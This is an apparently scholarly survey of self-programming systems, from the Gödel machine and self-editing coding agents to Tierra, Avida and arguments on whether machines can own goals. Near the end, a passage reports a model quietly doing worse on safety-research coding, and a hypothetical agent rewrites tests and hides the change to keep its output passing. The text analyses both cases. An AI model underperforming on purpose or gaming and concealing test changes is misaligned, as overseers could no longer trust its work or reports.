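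### Four test cases

Suppose a programmer adds a technique for producing faster machine code to a C compiler written in C. The new compiler applies the technique to other programs but is itself slow, because the old version compiled it. If it then compiles its own source code, the resulting compiler is fast too, and compiling the source again changes nothing. The compiler has sped itself up, but the programmer supplied the technique, so this is not self-programming.

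A program can also print its own text. This line of Python does:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The one-line self-copying program contains a template of itself and uses it twice, first as the pattern to fill in and then as the text that fills it. Von Neumann's self-building machine used its description twice in much the same way. Running the line produces a copy but no new procedure. A population of such programs would not develop new procedures by copying alone, but it might if copying errors occurred and the better copies spread.

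A neural network in training is a harder case. Usually a separate program compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the parameters, so the network does not change itself. If we count the training program as part of the system, the system modifies itself and may well acquire new procedures, as Finzi and colleagues' models did when they learned to infer a hidden table. But standard training applies each adjustment without checking whether it helped. Developers judge the results by comparing saved versions of the network and picking one.

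A coding agent that edits its own code can meet the whole definition. Suppose it notices that it wastes time rewriting whole files to change one line. It writes a tool that replaces a single line, tries the old and new tools on the same twenty tasks, and keeps the faster one. If the user had instead described the tool and approved the result, the agent would only have modified itself under instruction.

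### The 2012 definition and AERA

*Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012), the introduction to a journal's special issue on self-programming, gives a working definition of the term. It applies to a system with a fixed, finite set of basic actions. Given a goal, the system programs itself by combining those actions into a program that should reach the goal. The designers supply the principles for creating programs, and the system works out the details from experience as it runs.

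They distinguish three levels of self-programming, which sorting can illustrate. At level one, a system arranges the actions it already has, as the small evolutionary search did when it bred bubble sort from three compare-and-swap instructions. At level two, it can also add new basic actions, such as one that reverses a whole list. At level three, it can change the principles it uses to do this, for instance by replacing crossover with a better way to breed programs. More levels make a system more flexible but less stable and harder to analyse, and the levels can't continue indefinitely.

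Thórisson and colleagues exclude compiling and other "automatic programming" because the specification already contains everything the program will do. That is true of compilers, but a one-sentence specification of sorting doesn't include a method for sorting. They also exclude learning that only adjusts a program's parameters, yet they include reinforcement learning because what it learns amounts to a program for acting. Training a language model by reward fits both descriptions, since it is reinforcement learning that only adjusts parameters. Their distinction depends on separating a program's instructions from its parameters, but a neural network's parameters also serve as its instructions.

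Their definition also covers Koza's search for circuits. That search produced designs for other people and never changed its own method, so calling it self-programming seems to use the word "self" too loosely.

The editorial then compares approaches by their assumptions. Some assume unlimited time or memory, while others assume that both are limited. Some can reuse a finished program as a single action in another program. Some can learn new facts about their actions and goals, while others have only the knowledge they start with. Genetic programming evaluates a program after running it, whereas other methods evaluate it beforehand.

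Thórisson and colleagues consider limited resources and learning about actions and goals most important for general intelligence, meaning abilities about as broad as a person's. They argue that people are unlikely to build a generally intelligent system by hand. They expect a successful one to contain several hundred times as much self-written code as its designers supplied, and call this a logical necessity because the system must rewrite the code it learns with. But that reason shows only that the system must write some code, and a ten-line change might be enough. They also concede that without good guiding principles a self-programming system will do worse than an ordinary one, since more can go wrong.

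Nivel, Thórisson and others built a system called AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) along these lines. It followed an earlier design, Ikon Flux, which Thórisson and colleagues describe as a large collection of models that act as controllers. The system makes new models from experience, evaluates them against that experience and improves them. A higher level does the same for the workings of the lower one.

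In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), AERA's designers reported that a prototype had learned to hold a real-time conversation, including gestures, by watching people do it. The prototype started from a small "seed" of code and goals and could improve only within boundaries the designers had set. AERA fits the definition well because it both writes its models and evaluates them. But one demonstration is little evidence of how general the method is.

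### Leijnen's paradox

A short paper from 2011 makes self-programming look impossible. Leijnen, in *Thinking Outside the Box*, treats a program as a set of constraints on what a computer can do, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. A program that runs as intended constrains the machine completely.
2. To program itself, the machine would have to add a new constraint.
3. If the original program already implied that constraint, it is not new.
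4. If the program did not imply it, there was no room for it, because the machine was already fully constrained.

Leijnen's solution is to loosen the constraints first. Programming errors, hardware faults, random functions, and interaction with users or other programs can make a program deviate from its intended behavior, which allows new constraints to form. He admits that this is not enough, because noise gives the program no direction and creativity needs a purpose. He also accepts the odd consequence that a system becomes "less of a program itself" as it becomes more self-programming.

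His list includes pseudo-random functions, which undermines the argument. A pseudo-random generator is a deterministic program whose starting number fixes every output. If such a generator can allow something new, then complete constraint doesn't prevent novelty.

Interaction is a better solution. A program determines how the machine will respond to each possible input, but not which inputs will arrive. Suppose two copies of a program keep recombining whichever sorting routines run fastest on the lists they receive. If one copy gets short lists and the other gets long ones, after a month they may be using quite different procedures, and nobody could have worked out either one from the original program alone.

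One can also reject step 3. A deterministic search with no outside input can find a procedure that its author did not know, and that procedure is new in the way a theorem is new. If that kind of novelty is enough in mathematics, self-programming doesn't need noise.

### The Gödel machine

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that relies on proof instead. Its starting software, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary problem solver, and the other searches for proofs.

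The proof searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever people know about the environment, and the complete starting software, including the proof searcher. Including a full description of the software is not circular, for the same reason that a program can print its own text. The axioms also contain a utility function, which is a formula for what the machine should achieve. A typical one is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present step *t* to the end of its life at step *T*:

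*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

where *r* is the reward at each step and E is the average over what the environment might do.

The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine and a proof that running that program now has higher utility than continuing to search. When it finds both, the machine runs the program, which may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

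Suppose the machine has 1,000 seconds left, and each task takes ten seconds and earns one point. A rewrite that takes 20 seconds to install would cut the time per task to five seconds, raising the total from 100 points to 196. The machine would still not make this rewrite if it could expect more than 196 points by searching longer for a better one.

Because the machine always compares a rewrite with waiting for another, Schmidhuber can prove that each rewrite it makes is globally optimal, meaning that the machine could not have expected more reward by waiting. This optimality is relative to the axioms and the utility function, and the proof assumes that the axioms are consistent. The guarantee extends to later rewrites, since a change that led to bad ones would lower the expected reward.

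People supply the utility function, which Schmidhuber calls "arbitrary" and "user-defined" in an overview article, *2006* (2007). The machine can replace it, but only after proving that the new function is better by the standard of the old one. If the reward came from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine might also prove that its proof searcher wastes time, and delete it.

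The Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for proving that a change is an improvement, though Schmidhuber replies that a machine with a limited life has to reason about only a limited number of events. The practical difficulty is worse, because nobody knows how to derive from axioms whether, for example, a tool for running tests would help a coding agent or confuse it. The answer might depend on how the agent's language model was trained. The Gödel machine remains a theoretical design.

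### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system, the DGM, starts with one simple coding agent. The agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the model its prompts, tools and procedures. The scaffold is ordinary Python code, so the agent can edit it. Each round has four steps:

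1. The DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score improves an agent's chances and many offspring reduce them, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

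The first agent solved 20 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

The changes were sensible but not revolutionary. The agents gained the ability to view only a few lines of a file and to replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. The improvements carried over to another model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original, the first scaffold solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent.

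Zhang and colleagues also tested whether self-programming made a difference. When the first agent wrote every change, the gains soon tapered off. When the DGM kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later progress harder. In the main run, the score dropped twice along the line of agents that led to the best one, so a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have abandoned that line.

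Whether the DGM evaluates its own changes depends on what one counts as part of it. The agent writes the change, but a fixed program that no agent can edit tests the result and selects which agents have offspring. The DGM as a whole therefore programs itself, but the agent alone does only part of that work.

SICA, another agent from 2025, also edited its own code. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench problems rose from 17 to 53 percent in 15 rounds. These systems write a successor and do not change the running agent. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-agent was the first software agent to keep changing its own tools while it worked.

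### Better parents and better evidence

Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology published the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) in 2025. It picks parents differently from the DGM. An agent with a good score can have poor descendants, so the HGM pools each agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 12 of 40, while agent B solves 5 of 10 and its descendants solve 28 of 40. A has the better score, but the HGM will usually choose B because its pooled success rate is 66 percent, compared with 36 percent for A.

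Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, gave the parent more to learn from. In the DGM and HGM, a parent works from one failed attempt at one task. In their system, a parent can also compare its attempts at two tasks to find a recurring weakness, or look at how an agent from another line handled the same task. With the same language model and 200 test runs each, the HGM improved from 50.8 to 77.9 percent on a Polyglot subset and the new system to 93.2 percent. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, both started at 68.3 percent. The HGM reached 73.3 percent and the new system 78.3 percent, a difference of only three tasks.

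Scores from different papers are hard to compare because newer language models raise them all. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that the HGM's creators had reported 56.7 percent on those 60 tasks with a different model. That is lower than Liu and colleagues' starting score.

### Changing the method of change

The DGM also had a hand-written step, which no agent could edit, that turned past failures into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction by combining the agent that solves tasks and the agent that makes changes into a single program that can rewrite all of itself. In their runs, the program added to itself a record of how each version had scored and a memory of what had worked.

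They then tested whether the method of making changes had improved. They took programs that had practised on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, froze the part that makes changes, and gave it 50 tries at producing an agent that could grade mathematics. The original method produced agents with a median score of 0, and the practised one reached 0.63. Transferring only the part that makes changes gave 0.62, so nearly all the benefit came from that part.

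This is good evidence that a system became better at improving, but the gap was probably smaller than it looks. The first agent scored 0 because it didn't give its grades in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning the format. When the researchers allowed 200 tries and let the method keep changing, programs that started from scratch reached 0.61 and practised ones 0.64, a difference that could easily be chance.

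*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a less encouraging result. The system, AIDE², improves an agent that does AI research tasks such as training a model. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites of the agent and accepted seven, which raised the agent's score on hidden tests from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. But that second agent had written all the rewrites, so the research agent had not programmed itself.

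The researchers then let an improved version of the agent write the changes. Three of these runs ended at an average of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs with the human-engineered author. Srikanth and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. The improved agent could write the changes, but there is no evidence that it wrote them better than the human-engineered one.

### Changing the judge

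In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) also let the judge evolve. Their program contains a coder and a code reviewer. For a set period, one reviewer grades the coders' work, in addition to ordinary tests. A rival can then replace that reviewer only by doing better on a fixed set of code changes that have already been accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the system discards every score that depended on the old reviewer.

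The resulting coder passed 82.1 percent of unseen tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, against 75.0 percent for a search without the evolving reviewer. The fixed examples matter because, if the coder and reviewer were evaluated only against each other, they could gradually come to approve bad work.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that chooses changes to an agent without using task scores. In each round, ELITE makes seven separate changes to copies of the same agent. It then reads the resulting code, decides which changes fit together, and combines them in one new version. Fixed checks confirm only that the new version runs and still has its essential parts.

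On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, ELITE's agents improved from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. The DGM reached 86.7 percent and the HGM 88.3 percent, but both had used those same tasks to choose among agents. ELITE's agents did better than the DGM's and the HGM's on two other benchmarks.

Of these coding agents, ELITE comes closest to judging its own changes, but in a run that the researchers examined closely, two of the five accepted versions did worse than the ones they replaced. Without the fixed checks, the final agents averaged 59.4 percent, about where they had started.

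### Four points of comparison

| System | Who writes the change | Who judges it | Can the method of change itself change? | What no change can touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | The proof searcher | The proof | Yes, including the proof searcher | What the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the inputs |
| DGM, HGM and Mendel Gödel Machine | The parent agent | Test scores | In part: agents get better at editing code, but the surrounding procedure is fixed | The language model, the tests and the choice of parents |
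| Hyperagents | The part of the program that makes changes | Test scores | Yes | The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| AIDE² | A human-engineered agent | Hidden test scores | No, in the main run | The language models, the tests and the rule for accepting changes |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The part of the program that makes changes | Tests and an evolving reviewer | Yes | The language model, the scoring software and the fixed examples |
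| ELITE | The agent | The agent, after fixed checks | In part: the agent that writes the changes is itself revised | The language model and the checks |

None of the coding and research agents in the table retrained its own language model. The DGM's creators imagined an agent that rewrites its training script and trains a new model, but they left this out because of the computing power it would take. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) argues that an unchanged model must eventually limit how far an agent can improve, but that until then, rewriting the scaffold can make new kinds of change possible. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment to test this but has not run it. The DGM's results show that scaffold changes can more than double a score, but not how close the agent came to the limit.

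Retraining the model would not by itself give a system a new aim. The Gödel machine could replace all of its software, including its utility function, but only if the change scored higher under its existing utility function. People wrote its first utility function.

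## Programs without human-specified goals

Goal autonomy, the degree to which a system's aims come from the system itself, is low in the Gödel machine and in coding agents that edit themselves, but it can vary a good deal. Five grades cover most of the range:

1. People specify exactly what the program must do. In ProgramBench, the original program fixes the right output for every input.
2. People supply only a score. AlphaEvolve's matrix method had to use fewer multiplications, and nobody knew what such a method would look like.
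3. The system sets its own tasks, but people choose the reward. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, a language model that invents its own coding exercises, works this way.
4. People build a world with no objective in it, and the programs that copy themselves well persist. Tierra, a simulated computer full of self-copying programs, is the classic example.
5. The system's aims arise from keeping itself in existence, as a bacterium's movement toward food does. No machine clearly belongs here yet.

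A higher grade doesn't mean a more capable system. AlphaEvolve found its matrix method at grade two, while Tierra's programs did little except copy themselves.

### A model that writes its own exercises

Developers usually use rewards to train models on problems that people collected. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write the problems as well as solve them. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. For example, given a sorting program and the output 1, 2, 3, the model could answer with the input 3, 1, 2 or any other list that gives the same output. If the program is missing, the model sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description. A computer then runs the code to check the answer.

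The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. For writing an exercise, it gets 1 minus the share of its own attempts that solve the exercise, or 0 if all or none of them do. The reward is therefore 0.9 for an exercise it solves in one of ten attempts, and 0.1 for one it solves in nine. The formula gives the highest rewards for exercises that the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty.

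Training began with a single example program, which returned its input unchanged. The average score on standard tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4 for a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in code. Its coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6 and its mathematics average from 23.9 to 39.1, although every exercise was about code. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems collected by people, scored 48.6 overall.

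The "zero" in the title refers only to the exercises, since the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. People also chose the three kinds of exercise and the reward formula. The model could choose topics to practise, such as sorting or prime numbers, but not the purpose of the practice.

Later systems kept the human-set reward but changed how they checked the answers. In R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published in 2025, one copy of a model wrote mathematics problems for another, and the most common answer counted as correct. As the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 percent. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues at Meta instead had a model insert bugs into real software and then repair them, using tests to check the repairs. The model's score on a standard bug-fixing benchmark rose by 10.4 points.

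### Searching for novelty

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed dropping the objective. Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier ones. In a 2011 experiment, they evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. An ordinary search scored each robot by how close it ended up to the exit. The maze had dead ends near the exit, so this score favoured robots that got stuck in them. Novelty search scored each robot by how far it ended up from where other robots had stopped. It solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for the ordinary search.

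Lehman and Stanley did not reward the robots for reaching the exit, but they still chose a score, which measured how new a robot's final position was. If they had scored the length of its program instead, the search might have collected ever longer programs that all steered robots into the same wall. The maze's walls also helped by limiting the number of new places to go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, novelty search rarely found the exit. Novelty search therefore belongs at grade two, although its score measures something other than what the researchers wanted.

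### What Tierra rewarded

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted evolution with no preset score. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) complained that organisms in ordinary simulations are not free to "invent their own fitness functions". He built Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions, and put in one program of 80 instructions he had written by hand. The program finds its own beginning and end, works out its length, reserves that much memory, copies itself there and starts the copy running. Programs can read and run one another's code but can't overwrite it. Tierra occasionally flips a bit at random or makes an error in copying, so the copies vary.

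No program earned anything for performing a task. How many descendants it left depended on how fast it copied itself and how long it survived, and two parts of Tierra affected this:

- The slicer gave each program a turn on the processor. Ray could make the turns equal, which favoured short programs because they take less time to copy. He could also make them proportional to length, which favoured neither short nor long programs, or increase them faster than length, which favoured long ones.
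- The reaper deleted programs once memory was about 80 percent full, starting at the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom. An error generally moved a program up one place, and successfully executing either of two error-prone instructions generally moved it down one.

Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that apart from this nothing was predefined "except for the physics and chemistry of the universe they live in". That exception is quite large, since the physics included the slicer and the reaper. Tierra had no objective, but it favored quick copying and few errors, and Ray could adjust part of that bias.

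The evolved programs still went well beyond what he had put in. The original program marks its parts with short patterns, and a single mutation can turn the pattern that marks the copying routine into the one that marks the program's end. The mutated program then measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lacks the copying routine and can't reproduce alone. But when the offspring searches for the missing routine, it may find and run a neighbour's copy. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions executed. Programs of 79 instructions then evolved some resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite got around it. Other programs took control of a parasite's processor and made it copy them instead.

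Ray's design made parasites possible because he let programs run other programs' code and search a few hundred instructions beyond their own. But nobody asked for parasites, and the original program contained no instructions for parasitism.

### What Avida rewarded

Avida, a later system in the same tradition, is easy to mistake for a world without objectives because its programs also copy themselves and compete. But researchers can define tasks in it and set what happens when a program performs them, as *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains. The best-known experiment, by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, rewarded nine logic functions with extra processor time. Each program received a basic allowance in proportion to its length, and each function it performed multiplied that allowance:

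| Functions | Multiplier for each |
|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 16 |
| EQU | 32 |

A function counted only once in a program's life, and only if all 32 bits of the output were right. EQU, the hardest, gives a 1 wherever its two inputs agree, so 0011 and 0101 produce 1001. The rewards multiplied, so a program that performed all nine functions got about 34 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

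Each population started as 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but perform none of the functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations produced more distinct programs on average. But no particular simpler function was necessary. When the researchers removed the reward for one or two of them at a time, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. The rewards for simpler functions helped in the same way as partial credit for Stimpson's sorting programs.

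Harmful mutations could also be steps toward EQU. In one population that the researchers traced mutation by mutation, a change destroyed the NAND function and more than halved the program's fitness. The next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers undid the harmful change, EQU disappeared too. The researchers had therefore set the goal but not the sequence of mutations that reached it.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a good answer if the question is whether complex features can arise by mutation and selection. But it doesn't show that the programs had more goal autonomy, since people decided that EQU was worth having. Avida belongs between grades two and four, because people scored the logic functions but not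 the programs' competition to copy themselves.

### Self-copying programs from random code

In both Tierra and Avida, people wrote the first self-copying program. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, in a variant of Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program for a limited number of steps, and separated the halves again. Instructions and data shared the same bytes, so a program could rewrite itself and its partner while it ran. Nothing scored the programs, and none was added or removed.

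A program that copies itself over its partner turns one copy into two, then four, and can soon fill most of the memory. The researchers detected such takeovers by compressing the whole memory, because many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. Takeovers happened within 16,000 rounds in about 40 percent of 1,000 runs.

The self-copying programs might have been in the random code from the start, or random mutation might have produced them. Three controls tested these explanations, each with 1,000 runs:

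- When the runs lasted only 128 rounds, takeovers happened in just three.
- When the researchers added one handwritten self-copying program, takeovers happened within 128 rounds in 22 percent. A program that was there at the start would therefore have had a fair chance of showing itself.
- With no mutations and a fixed schedule of pairings, about half of the runs had takeovers within 16,000 rounds.

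Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

A follow-up study that included two of the original researchers undermines part of this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector for individual self-copying programs, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. It runs a candidate beside random code, takes the resulting copy, and repeats this for five generations. In the original system, the first self-copying program appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing completely random programs took 29 million. But when half of the random bytes were instructions, it took only 450,000, and after one more small adjustment, 94,000. (The paper calls this last figure a 25-fold improvement, but its own counts make it 53-fold.)

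Interaction between programs is therefore a poor way to find a self-copying program, though such a program needs interaction to spread. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Koza had earlier noticed that random search could also find self-copying programs in the language Lisp.

Whether self-copying programs arise also depends heavily on the language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, they took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a self-copying program arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write took 60 bytes. They also made a variant of SUBLEQ in which 25 bytes were enough, but still none appeared.

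People chose the instructions and put programs side by side, which strongly influenced whether copying would arise. They did not reward copying or tell any program to do it, so they made copying likely without giving the programs a goal.

These programs may not literally try to copy themselves. Programs that happened to copy themselves became common, and the others got overwritten. A 64-byte program doesn't need to represent copying as a goal in order to copy itself. At grade four, then, a program without a human-specified goal doesn't necessarily have a goal of its own.

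### Whether a designed system's goals belong to its designer

Many people think that no machine could ever have a goal of its own, because somebody made it. The argument has three premises:

1. A designed system has only the goals that its design gives it.
2. The designer chose the design.
3. A goal that a system got from someone else belongs to that person and not to the system.

Premise 1 is plausible if a system's design includes everything that evolution or training has built into it, but that makes premise 2 doubtful. Ray designed Tierra's computer and its first program, but he didn't design the parasites. Similarly, a language model's developers choose its training data and rewards but not its individual parameters. A defender can answer that designers are responsible for whatever their choices lead to. That may be true, but being responsible for a goal is different from owning it.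 A daughter's wish to become a violinist is her own, even though her parents may be responsible for it because they filled the house with violins.

The violinist is also a problem for premise 3. People get many of their aims from parents, teachers and advertisers, and most of us don't conclude that the aims belong to those sources. The defender might say that a person can reject an aim she was taught. Some machines can decline a request too, but their developers usually trained them to do so, which again raises the question of whether an aim that came from someone else can be one's own.

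The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the comparison with people much further in his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule for four hundred years. You build a robot to carry the capsule around, find energy and avoid danger. You can't foresee what it will meet, so it must be able to set its own goals and make deals with other robots. After a century or two it might be pursuing projects you would never have approved, but according to premise 3, its goals are still only yours.

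Dennett then turned to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who described people as survival machines for their genes. Hunger, fear and love of one's children are common because they helped genes get copied. If the robot's goals belong to you because you built it to serve your interests, then our goals ought to belong to our genes, which few people would accept. Dennett accepted that our goals are derived in the same way as the robot's, but he argued that no other kind exists, so a goal can be derived and still be real.

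The usual objection is that genes don't want anything. The robot's builder had a goal before building it, whereas natural selection had none. This suggests a narrower premise 3, that a goal belongs to someone else only if that person had it first. The narrower premise still applies to the robot, but not to Tierra's parasites, because nobody had the goal of living off a neighbour's copying routine.

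It also makes ownership depend entirely on history. Imagine two identical robots, one built by an engineer and the other assembled by chance. They would always behave alike, yet only the second could have goals of its own. The defender might accept this, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is worthless even though it is identical to a real one. But we care who printed a banknote because a currency needs a controlled supply, and it is hard to see a similar reason to care where goals came from.

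Dennett's argument seems to show that a goal can be a system's own even if it came from outside. But it gives no reason to think that any present machine has goals of its own, since a system could lack them for other reasons.

### The enactive argument

One such reason comes from enactivism, a school of cognitive science that sees the mind as an extension of what living things do to stay alive. Its supporters can agree with Dennett that evolution shaped our aims and still hold that organisms have something machines lack. Their argument goes roughly like this:

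1. A system has goals of its own only if something is at stake for it.
2. Something is at stake for a system only if it must keep acting in order to exist.
3. Machines exist whether or not they act.
4. So machines have no goals of their own.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, take their central comparison from the philosopher Hans Jonas. A target-seeking torpedo uses feedback to correct its course, much as an animal does when chasing prey. But a torpedo still exists when it is switched off, while an organism soon ceases to exist if its metabolism stops. Froese and Ziemke apply the same reasoning to a robot with two inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. They think that although the inputs affect what the robot does, describing it as wanting to drink is metaphorical at best.

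Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that a cell's first goal is to stay alive and that nobody gave it this goal, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from outside. In Jaeger's account, the cell keeps itself alive through processes that depend on one another. Metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the right chemical conditions, which the cell maintains by moving substances through its membrane. The membrane consists of fats and proteins that the metabolism made.

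Premise 1 depends on what "at stake" means. Jaeger says that this kind of agency requires neither thought nor intention, so even a bacterium has its own goals. In that case, "at stake" has to mean something like being in danger of ceasing to exist, not minding what happens. Premise 1 then needs its own defence, because it no longer draws on the ordinary idea of caring about something. Someone who thinks that goals require feelings would probably say that neither the bacterium nor the torpedo has goals.

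Premise 2 fits hunger well but fits many other human aims badly. People spend years on novels and theorems that do nothing to keep them alive. A novelist whose body no longer needed food, air or repair would presumably still want to finish her book. Enactivists can reply that only a being that once had to maintain itself could have developed such a wish, but this is a claim about how aims begin and would need separate evidence. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that the link between meaning and metabolism is not logically necessary, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent the whole theory is.

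Self-maintenance alone also seems not enough to give something goals. A candle flame maintains itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but few people would say it has goals. Jaeger answers that organisms also construct the things that channel their own processes, such as enzymes and membranes. This does distinguish them from flames, but it is not obvious why goals should begin with this kind of construction.

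Premise 3 is true of a torpedo but may not be true of Tierra, where a line of programs that stopped copying would vanish because the reaper deletes old programs. Enactivists have a good reply, which is that copying makes another program but does nothing to preserve the first. They can add that no Tierran program builds or repairs the processor it runs on, while a cell builds the machinery that reads its genes. *Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) distinguishes behavioural autonomy, which concerns what a system can do without help, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns whether it produces and maintains itself. Tierra's programs have some behavioural autonomy and little constitutive autonomy.

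Whether a machine could have constitutive autonomy is a separate question. Froese and Di Paolo examined a simulated model and concluded that it did not meet all the criteria, though they thought such models were promising. Jaeger grants that programs can emulate self-production, as in von Neumann's work, but argues that a simulation of an organism will always leave something out. He predicts that artificial general intelligence, if it is ever created, will come from a biology laboratory. The three premises do not rule out a robot that makes and replaces its own parts and falls apart if it stops doing so. Such a machine would be a better candidate for grade five than any program running on hardware that people maintain.

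In 2022 Andrea Roli, Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued that nobody can list in advance every use of an ordinary object. A screwdriver can turn screws, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and the list has no end. In their view, an organism discovers such uses because it has needs, while an algorithm can choose only among possibilities that its formal world already contains.

Tierra's parasites are some evidence against this claim. Ray had not listed a neighbour's copying routine as something a program could use, yet programs came to use it. Roli and colleagues could reply that Tierra's instruction set allowed this from the beginning. But the laws of physics also always allowed every use of a screwdriver, and people still find new ones. A fixed instruction set shouldn't by itself prevent a program from finding new uses either.

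### Departing from an instruction

A machine can depart from an instruction without pursuing goals of its own, though people often take disobedience as a sign of such goals. For example, a faulty calculator gives wrong sums, and GenProg was still maximising its score when it deleted the target files.

Some cases are harder to classify. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse coding work, without saying so, when the work was framed as safety research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The model might have learned to hold back on requests that resemble ones it should refuse, reward training might have had an unintended side effect, or the model might have had a lasting aim of hindering such research. Only the last would be a goal, and the drop in quality alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is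 right.

In 1890 the American psychologist William James suggested a useful test for whether a system has a goal. A system with a goal tries other means when an obstacle blocks the usual ones. Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if someone puts a card in the way, they press against it forever. Romeo wants to reach Juliet, and if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round.

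Suppose a coding agent keeps sorting lists in descending order although the user asked for ascending. If it stops once the user rewords the request, it probably misread the first version. If it rewrites the tests to accept descending lists, and hides the change when someone locks the test files, it seems to be finding new ways to reach the same result. That would be decent evidence that it has a goal, but not of where the goal came from. AlphaDev searched for shorter sorting routines using whatever instructions worked, but that aim came entirely from DeepMind.

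To find the goal's source, researchers would have to examine the agent's training, for example by training several copies with the same data and rewards but different random starting parameters. If every copy persisted in using descending order, something in the data or rewards would probably be responsible, even if nobody had put it there on purpose. If only one did, chance would be the likely cause, and in that case the goal would not have come from anyone else.

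## Whether replacing humans requires originality or goals of one's own

A coding agent that keeps sorting lists in descending order may have a goal, perhaps even one that nobody gave it, but it cannot replace anyone. Whether machines could replace humans as the dominant intelligence depends partly on what "dominant" means.

### Being the most capable and being in control

One kind of agent can dominate others by doing most of the things that matter better than they do. It can also dominate by being in control, so that its decisions determine what happens and others can't easily overrule them. People rarely distinguish the two because humans have long been both the most capable and in control.

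Suppose a hospital buys a program that diagnoses patients better than any of its doctors. The doctors read the program's reports and decide on the treatment themselves, so they are in control even though the program is more capable, at least at diagnosis.

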